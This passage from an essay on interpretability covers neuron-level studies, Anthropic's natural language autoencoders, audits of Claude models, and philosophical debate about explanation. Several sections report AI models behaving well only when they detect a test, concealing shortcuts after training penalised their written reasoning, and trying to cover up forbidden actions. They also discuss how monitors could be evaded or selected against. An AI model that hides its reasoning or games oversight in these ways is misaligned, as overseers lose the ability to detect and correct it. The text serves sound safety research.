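The figures of 1.7 and 90 per cent measure different things, so they cannot be read as a simple rise. The 1.7 per cent figure is for whole neurons in GPT-2, and a neuron counts only if a description predicts its activations. The 90 per cent figure is for single poles in a much newer model, and a pole counts if it is judged to have one main job. Better tools, better-behaved networks and the easier second test may all have contributed to the difference.

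The count also depends on how strong an activation must be to be included. One neuron responds most strongly to the *Titanic*, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. If its activations for these were 10, 4 and 2, the neuron would have one function at a cut-off of 5, two related functions at a cut-off of 3, and three at a cut-off of 1. Cammarata says the 90 per cent depends on such choices and is only a rough guide. He also describes a measurement error that made neurons look worse. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's seemingly unrelated responses came just before the word "boat", but his tool analysed only the preceding text and so missed the connection.

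Goodfire also has a commercial interest in finding that networks are legible, because customers would then have more reason to buy its interpretability products. That is a reason to want outside tests, which are possible because the Qwen models are open.

### Three tests of legible neurons

In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, tested the idea on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and sends each token to only a few experts.

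The researchers first tested whether most activations matter at all. For each token, they kept the strongest 7.8 per cent of activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the right next token. If the loss was 2 before, a rise of 2.9 per cent lowers the typical probability from 13.5 to 12.8 per cent. That drop is modest, but an average can hide much larger drops on rare tokens.

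Tigges and colleagues next traced which earlier neurons caused each strong activation and which later neurons it affected, then grouped the cases that worked alike. For most neurons, all the cases fell into one group, or one group accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. They accept that some neurons have several distinct roles. For example, one that responds to Colorado occasionally responds to tornadoes.

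Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a description of each. Using only the description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This comparison is easy because even a description that is too broad can score well. For example, "American states" would do well for the Colorado neuron, because random text seldom mentions any state.

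In a harder test, the researchers deleted a neuron, had a model predict its strong activations from the description, and substituted the predictions for the real values. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that perfect predictions would have repaired. For example, if deleting the neuron did 10 units of damage and perfect predictions would repair 8, a score of 73 per cent would mean that the model's predictions repaired about 5.8. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which they would be unlikely to manage with a wrong idea of what those neurons respond to.

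These results mostly concern the top and bottom 3 per cent of a neuron's activations. Zimmermann and colleagues had found that extreme examples are a poor guide to how image classifiers respond to less extreme photographs. Tigges and colleagues partly address this problem, since their first test suggests that weaker activations matter little to the output. But thousands of weak activations may still matter together, as thousands of weak connections did in Elimadi's study of GPT-2 Small.

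### What a neuron adds

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, examined both what activates a neuron and what the neuron contributes to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to questions about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it pushes the model towards the word "John". An automated description of what activates the neuron didn't mention the name.

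In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once only about 1 per cent of the time or less. A neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions, for example through its two poles. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact. A fact spread across many neurons can therefore still be understood, though explaining it takes longer.

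*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), by the same researchers, tested whether such neurons are useful. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also helped show that most methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge appear to hide it rather than remove it.

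Like Goodfire, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons can describe a language model compactly. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they found neurons to be as sparse as the entries of a sparse autoencoder, and used them to trace circuits.

### A smaller share of a larger number

The low share of activations that Tigges and colleagues had to keep comes from one model. In the pseudonymous post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. For each model, the author measured the smallest share of neurons that could stay active on each token without raising the loss by more than 2.9 per cent.

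In all four families of ordinary models, those without experts, the share fell as the models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 family it went from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number of neurons needed per token rose about twentyfold:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
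| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Reading the labels of the 286,000 neurons behind a single token, at one per second, would take more than three days. Even if each neuron has one job, that doesn't by itself give a short explanation of what a large model does. The claim that each neuron has one job could still be true, and inneratom-ai plans to test it separately.

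The post also questions how specialised the experts' neurons are. A neuron inside an expert processes only the tokens that the model sends there, so if an expert receives only computer code, every neuron in it will look like a specialist in code. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering program made neurons look almost as selective as the model's own sorting did. inneratom-ai hasn't repeated this check on the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. Tigges and colleagues also left untouched a shared expert that processes every token. If it is included, their rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons.

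Reactions to Cammarata's essay, which came before the companion paper, ranged from delight to dismissal. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but said it did not significantly change the big picture of the field. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* also quotes Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers the work little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models.

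Hilton's figure and the 90 per cent could both be roughly right, because naming parts is different from understanding what they do together. Each neuron in the earlier four-neuron network had a short, exact description, but it took further work to find that the network ran two methods at once. Cammarata agrees that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) also points out that outsiders don't know whether the methods apply to companies' models with unpublished designs.

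### Turning activations into words

Anthropic has taken a different approach, in which a language model describes activations in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with three copies of the model they want to study. They leave one unchanged and record its activations at a layer about two-thirds of the way through. The second copy, the verbaliser, receives one token's activations and writes a few paragraphs of text. The third, the reconstructor, reads only this text and has to produce the original activations. If h is the list of activations and h′ the reconstruction, training lowers the average of

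|h − h′|²

One copy, the reconstructor, learns by gradient descent on its error. The other, the verbaliser, learns by trial and error, because gradients can't pass back through a choice of words. It writes several explanations of the same activations, and training makes it more likely to write those that led to good reconstructions.

The researchers measure success by the share of variation explained, 1 − (average of |h − h′|²)/(average of |h − m|²), where h is an activation, h′ is its reconstruction, and m is the average activation. If guessing m every time gives an error of 1 and the reconstructor's error is 0.3, the share is 0.7. After training, the autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

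This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The researchers first trained both copies on another model's summaries of the text that had produced each set of activations. This training alone gave a share of 0.3 to 0.4. A penalty for drifting from ordinary language helped keep the later explanations readable.

In a similar round trip, CycleGAN learned to hide a photograph in the faint texture of a map. A verbaliser could likewise learn to hide information in word order or punctuation, where no human reader would notice it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French before reconstruction. The share of variation explained fell only slightly, and the gap didn't grow over training. Condensing an explanation to two or three sentences lowered the share much more, but condensing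 also removes ordinary information. These tests therefore show little sign of a hidden code so far.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method before it released Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such conversations, the explanations mentioned the eventual language well before the model switched to it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. In the Russian case, they suggested that the user's first language was "really" Russian. The word "vodka" was a possible cue, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". The researchers guessed that some training examples had questions translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they then found such examples in the training data.

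In another case, the model had to do a sum with a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model gave the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the calculator's different result. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before it called the tool. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch rather than planned to deceive. A second method, which traces how sparse autoencoder features affect the output, showed that both numbers influenced the answer and that 491 had more effect.

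These checks don't rely on the autoencoder, but the researchers who built it carried them out. The check against the training data is the most convincing, because an explanation led to a specific guess about something outside the network, and the guess was right. Anthropic has released its code and several trained autoencoders for open models, so other researchers can run their own checks.

The researchers also intervened on the model by editing an explanation, running the old and new versions through the reconstructor, and adding the difference to the model's activations. In one experiment, Claude had to name an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it nearly always named an even number. Replacing "reward" with "penalty" in the explanation produced odd answers more often than adding a random change did. Replacing a rabbit with a mouse in an explanation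 changed a poem's rhyme about half the time, sometimes clumsily. The explanations therefore capture, if imperfectly, something that affects the output.

It is harder to judge what the explanations reveal about tests. A model that behaves well only when its input looks like a test can pass every test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding. The explanations referred to an evaluation in 16 per cent of cases, although Claude never mentioned one in its output. The figure was 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1 per cent in ordinary conversations.

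A conversation counted if an explanation for any of 50 randomly chosen tokens referred to an evaluation. A false alarm rate of only 0.1 per cent per explanation would make about 5 per cent of conversations count by accident, so the low figure for ordinary conversations is reassuring. But some of the explanations that counted only noted that the text had the format of a known benchmark. The verbaliser is a capable language model and might infer this from the activations even if nothing in Claude's processing depends on it. Linear probes have the same weakness. When the researchers rewrote tests to be more realistic, the explanations mentioned evaluations less often, as expected. This is useful evidence, but the rewriting also removed clues that the verbaliser could have used to guess that the text was a test.

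The explanations also contain false details. One quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that contained nothing like it. Another named a particular Korean chronicle when the text was about Korean historical records in general. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors were common and didn't become rarer with training. General themes were more reliable than specifics, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more often true. Removing a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a single claim was true.

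Training may permit these inventions because a wrong detail can still convey the right theme. Given the name of a Korean chronicle, the reconstructor will probably produce activations suitable for a text on Korean history, so the verbaliser is rewarded even if the name is wrong. A reader can check claims about the text against the text itself, but has nothing comparable for checking claims about the model's unspoken reasoning. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger yogesh objects that the verbaliser may therefore invent the reasoning it is supposed to monitor, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which claim.

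In a test with a known answer, automated auditors investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to have a single hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe. Human teams had taken part in the same kind of exercise the year before. With the autoencoder but no access to the training data that had implanted the motive, the auditors found it 12 to 15 per cent of the time. Without the autoencoder, they succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other internal tools.

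The verbaliser also needs a lot of compute, because it generates hundreds of tokens for each token it explains. Explaining a 10,000-token conversation would take millions of tokens. Anthropic therefore considers the method impractical for reading whole transcripts or for large-scale monitoring during training.

### From complete explanations to limited uses

The two largest corporate teams in this field have changed their aims. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that their group at Google DeepMind had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and turned to problems with measurable results. They thought near-complete explanations were still far out of reach, but that partial ones had already been useful.

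Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no bad behaviour on Anthropic's usual tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. They did not need a full account of the model to do this. The experiment is better evidence than a readable description would be, because removing the direction changed what the model did.

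The group's work on sparse autoencoders was another reason. It had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately they reconstructed activations, without knowing how a given error affected anyone's understanding of the model. The researchers learned more when they tried to use the autoencoders. For example, they had expected classifiers built on a few dictionary entries to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Nanda and colleagues don't rule out that more ambitious work could eventually succeed.

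One reader replied that the most important discoveries rarely start from a plan for their use, and that Newton could not have predicted the effects of mechanics before inventing it. That is a fair point about science in general, but a team can pursue open-ended questions and still check its methods on tasks with measurable results, as the DeepMind researchers also recommend.

Anthropic made a similar change a year later. Its interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of networks' mechanisms, but now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The main reason is urgency. Companies have relied on reading models' written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Models have also attacked real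 computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why.

The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops, and that researchers still poorly understand the limits of many of them.

Anthropic now runs monitors that inspect activations in its working systems. Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, which is sensible given how often the verbaliser invents details. An unreliable monitor can still be useful if a person checks its alarms by other means, as the researchers did when they searched for the mistranslated training data, but the absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

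### When training acts on the explanation

All these methods work less well if training changes the evidence they rely on. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes an accidental case, in which a training run applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

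For example, suppose a shortcut always earns 1 point, honest work earns 0.7 on average, and mentioning a shortcut loses 2 points. A model then scores −1 if it takes the shortcut and mentions it, 0.7 if it works honestly, and 1 if it takes the shortcut silently. Training will therefore favour taking the shortcut silently, even though the penalty was meant to favour honest work. Someone who counted only open mentions would think the model had improved. Google cites the episode to explain why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

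The penalty acts as a discriminator that receives only the text. In *ROAD*, the faults that remained in a generator's pictures were mostly those its own discriminator was least able to detect. Something similar could happen with a monitor that reads activations. If developers trained a model to avoid alarms from a natural language autoencoder, they would reward both harmless processing and any harmful processing that the verbaliser described as harmless.

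This pressure can arise without any penalty in the training objective. Suppose a company trains ten versions of a model, and each takes shortcuts in 10 per cent of tasks. A monitor catches nine-tenths of the shortcuts in some versions but only half in others, so it flags between 5 and 9 per cent of tasks, depending on the version. If the company releases the version with the fewest alarms, it will have chosen the one in which the monitor detects the smallest share of shortcuts. To find this out, the company would need a second monitor that it had not used to train or choose the model, much as Abadi and Andersen had to train new Eves to find out how much Alice's ciphertext revealed.

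## Whether a simplified model of a network counts as an explanation

Every explanation of a large network described so far leaves out most of the network. The circuit that reproduced 91 per cent of the robust GPT-2 Small's preference for the right name kept 1,000 of 32,491 connections. Anthropic's verbaliser turns a long list of activations into a few paragraphs, and some of the details are false. Whether these count as explanations is partly a matter of definition, but the answer has practical consequences. If an explanation can't leave things out, nobody will ever explain a large network, and people who need reasons for a model's output should use simpler models. If it can, researchers need a way to tell harmless omissions from misleading ones.

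### Opaque to whom, and in what respect

Much of this debate starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know all of its relevant steps. In a stronger version, human limits prevent the person from ever knowing them. An image generator with two billion weights is opaque in the stronger sense to anyone who needs to follow every multiplication, but someone asking why a generated church has a door may not need to. If an explanation omits only steps irrelevant to the question, the process is no longer opaque for that question. The definition therefore doesn't rule out simplified explanations, but it leaves open which steps are relevant.

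Jenna Burrell (2016) distinguished three sources of opacity. A company may keep its system secret, people may lack the skill to read it, or the system may optimise over so many variables at once that its workings don't match the way people reason. A network's builders have the weights and the skill, so only the third source affects them.

Kathleen Creel (2020) distinguished three things a person might know about a computer system: its algorithm, how the code carries out the algorithm, and what happened in a particular run. For the generator of church scenes that Bau and colleagues dissected, the answers differ between the program that trained the network and the network that came out of it:

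| What the builders might know | Training program | Trained generator |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm | Yes: alternating steps for the two networks | Only fragments, such as units that help to draw trees |
| How the code carries it out | Yes, apart from details of standard software | They can read the weights but mostly don't know their roles |
| What happened in one run | Yes, if they kept a log | Yes: every activation behind a given picture |

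A full log of training is feasible. If the discriminator has 20 million weights of four bytes each, a copy is 80 megabytes. Saving one after each of 500,000 steps would take 40 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. The builders could use the log to trace a strange picture to a corrupted batch of photographs or a hardware fault, but it wouldn't give them the generator's algorithm.

### The case against approximate explanations

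The best-known argument against simplified accounts is in Rudin's (2018) *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. In the methods Rudin criticises, an explanation is a second model that imitates most of what the first one does. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original, so if people still need the original, the explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and a person affected by a decision can't tell whether theirs is one of those cases.

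Two models can also make the same predictions in different ways. American courts use a commercial program called COMPAS to predict whether people will be arrested again after release. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its predictions, found that their model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data, so a model that uses race could imitate one that uses only age and criminal history. Rudin would call such imitations "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

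Saliency maps can leave out too much to be useful, because they show which pixels matter but not how the network uses them. In Rudin's example, the map of the evidence that a photograph shows a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the map of the evidence that it shows a flute.

Rudin recommends replacing opaque models with readable ones where the stakes are high. Three rules about age and past crimes predict new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of these, a person's form has about a 73 per cent chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. The team could read the models, which helped them find errors in the data and significantly improve the predictions.

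This argument is strong for data with a modest number of meaningful columns. It helps less with image generators and language models, because nobody has a set of readable rules that can do what these models do. Rudin thinks designers can build some forms of interpretability into image classifiers without losing accuracy, but the rest of the classifier would still need explaining.

The claim that explanations must be wrong also applies only to imitations that stand in for the whole model. A statement can be incomplete and still true in every case. For example, "This model does not use the applicant's postcode" doesn't reproduce any of the model's decisions, but the builders can prove it by showing that every weight on the postcode is zero. Interventions partly address the complaint about COMPAS, because they test the parts of a model that produce an output as well as the output itself. They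 don't fully address it, because two different circuits can each reproduce the same behaviour.

### Useful falsehoods

Defenders of simplified explanations point out that scientists use them all the time. The textbook formula for a pendulum's period, 2π√(L/g), where L is the pendulum's length and g is the acceleration due to gravity, assumes a very small swing. If the pendulum swings 20 degrees to each side, the true period is about 0.8 per cent longer, and at 90 degrees it is about 18 per cent longer. The formula is never exactly right, but it correctly explains why a pendulum four times as long takes twice as long to swing, because the percentage error is the same for both if they start from the same angle.

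Physicists can rely on the formula because they know where it fails and by how much. An explanation of a network can sometimes meet the same standard. After its training step, the first neuron of the three-neuron network had weights 0.92 and −1.04, so it was no longer exact to describe it as measuring how far the first input, a, exceeds the second, b. That description gives a − b, but the neuron's total before the ReLU is 0.92a − 1.04b, which is lower by 0.08a + 0.04b. If both inputs are between 0 and 1, the description is off by at most 0.12, and the ReLU can't increase the error. Anyone who can tolerate an error of that size can safely use the simple description.

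For large networks, researchers usually know only a simplified model's average error over a sample of inputs. An average error of 10 per cent could mean a small error everywhere or a complete failure on one input in ten. Rudin worries about the second possibility, and successful simplifications in physics don't rule it out. The most reasonable view is that a simplified model explains a particular behaviour if what it leaves out makes little difference to that behaviour and someone has established the range of inputs for which this holds. The GPT-2 circuit only partly meets this standard, because Elimadi tested it on just 200 prompts of one kind.

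In 2025, Iwan Williams, Ninell Oldenburg and colleagues argued in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers need philosophers' help to clarify their concepts and refine their methods. Buijsman (2026) also treats what it means to explain a machine-learning system as a philosophical question raised by the technical methods. The inconsistent use of the word "feature" supports their case. Ilyas and colleagues use it for any function that turns an image into a number, while others mean a direction in the space of activations. Two teams could therefore count different numbers of features in a network even if they agree about how it works. Méloux and colleagues avoid some of these disputes by taking a statistical view and measuring an explanation's error on a stated set of questions, but someone still has to decide which questions matter.

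### Understanding the world through a network

Scientists often use networks to understand something else, such as a disease or a climate. Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that a network's complexity is not the main obstacle to this. Sullivan starts from a much simpler model, Thomas Schelling's account of segregated neighbourhoods, which he first worked out with two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. If more than 70 per cent of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest empty square. After enough moves the board is segregated, although no coin needed more than 30 per cent of its neighbours to be like itself.

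The model shows that mild preferences could produce segregation, but not that they did in any real city. Settling that requires evidence about how people choose where to live, which closer study of the coins can't provide. Researchers found some limited evidence of this kind only many years later. Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence "link uncertainty".

Sullivan then compares three networks that are about equally opaque:

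- One recognises melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs. Doctors already know a great deal about how the appearance of a mole relates to cancer, so the link is good.
- Deep Patient predicts 78 medical problems from patients' records. It had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. It may therefore rely partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, so the link is uncertain.
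- The third guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five photographs of each of two men, one gay and one straight, it scored 91 per cent at telling which was which. Its designers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also used grooming and the way people pose, so the link is very weak.

Sullivan concludes that the link matters more than the opacity, because the networks are equally opaque but teach us very different amounts. This is convincing for the third network, since even complete knowledge of its weights would not make grooming evidence about hormones. It is less convincing as a general rule, because researchers have to understand Deep Patient well enough to know which cues it uses before they can find out whether it relies on signs of disease or on doctors' habits.

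Sullivan accepts that people could learn little from a network if they knew only its inputs and outputs, but argues that modellers know more than this from the training process and from saliency maps. That seems optimistic, given how often saliency maps failed to reveal planted triggers. Critics have also objected that the argument works for a weak kind of understanding, but not for understanding why something happens.

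Boge argues that link uncertainty does not go far enough, because deep learning hides both how the network learns and, separately, what it has learned about the data. Researchers can investigate what it has learned without looking at the weights. In a study of simulated particle collisions, physicists removed all information about a hypothetical particle's mass from the data and checked whether a network could still recognise the particle. For one version of the particle it could not, so mass must have been the useful cue. For another version it still had some success, until the physicists also removed a quantity related to the angles at which the particles flew apart.

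This method works only for quantities that physicists have already defined. Boge is most concerned about discoveries that need a new concept. A network trained without labels might pick out a group of strange collisions using a combination of measurements that appears in no theory, and physicists wouldn't know what to remove. So far this hasn't happened. In *AI's black box problem*, Malone describes such a search, which physicists at the Large Hadron Collider reported in 2024. It found no significant departure from existing theory.

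In a later paper, *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan compares scientific networks to highly idealised toy models, which can be useful without resembling what they model. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, treats such networks as phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without identifying its cause. That description fits a GAN well, because its objective requires only that generated churches match the photographs in distribution. Even a complete account of how the generator places doors would not explain why architects put doors where they do.

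### Whether anyone needs the explanation

Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that interpretability is usually a means to some other end, which people can often reach more directly. Someone worried about discrimination can compare a model's error rates for different groups, and someone deciding whether to rely on it can check how well it has performed in the past.

Duede (2022) makes a similar point about science, separating how a discovery comes about from how scientists justify it. If an opaque network suggests that a compound kills bacteria, a laboratory test can justify the claim regardless of how the network arrived at it. David Sutherland, a physicist Malone interviewed, considers reproducible results more important than interpretable models. In a 2016 Nature article that Scientific American reprinted, the computer scientist Pierre Baldi points out that people trust their brains while having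 no idea how brains work.

These arguments are good when the tests resemble the situations in which people will use the network. This is harder to ensure when the network faces opponents. KataGo played well against ordinary players despite being vulnerable to the ring attack, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed its usual tests but behaved worse once researchers removed a direction associated with being tested. An explanation could point to failures that nobody has thought to test for, though an opponent trained to beat KataGo found the ring attack without one.

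Sometimes people also have to act before a test is possible. Andrea Vedaldi of Oxford imagines such a case in the article that Scientific American reprinted. A network trained on old mammograms predicts cancer in a healthy woman from signs that doctors don't know about. She would have to decide whether to have a preventive mastectomy without knowing her risk factor. Sullivan argues in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that a model needs both better outside evidence and more transparency when the risk of harmful error is higher. This brings Sullivan closer to Rudin on high-stakes decisions.

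### When the answer itself makes no sense

Mario Krenn worries about a future of solutions that physicists can't understand, and that worry would remain even if researchers could read networks perfectly. He calls this future the "dystopia of future science", according to Newsroom America's summary of an excerpt from *The Prediction Revolution* (Huckins, 2026), which MIT Technology Review published in November 2026 as "AI learns from us. How can we learn from AI?". He considers it unacceptable because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles.

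Researchers might extract a fundamental law from a network and find that it makes no sense to them. For example, a formula with 10,000 terms could be fully visible and match every experiment, yet physicists might be unable to say why it has those terms. Better tools for reading networks wouldn't help, because the difficulty would lie in the law itself.

How often this happens will depend partly on the subject. In 2009 a program called Eureqa rediscovered Newton's laws of motion from observations of pendulums, which it could do because a short law exists. Its models usually have about a dozen parameters, while a neural network has millions. According to Scientific American, some researchers think the weather and the stock market may have no such short description. Scientists would then have to choose between an accurate model that nobody can follow and a simpler one that is sometimes wrong.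 *A new kind of science* (2026) discusses whether AI is already turning science from a search for causes into a search for correlations.

Recent progress in physics doesn't yet show that Krenn is right. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a set of unpublished research problems that each take a leading physicist about a day. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90 per cent of them. But physicists had already solved these problems, so each has at least one solution that people can understand. A better test would use problems that no person has solved. Once experiments had confirmed the AI's answers, physicists could study those answers and then try related problems without its help.
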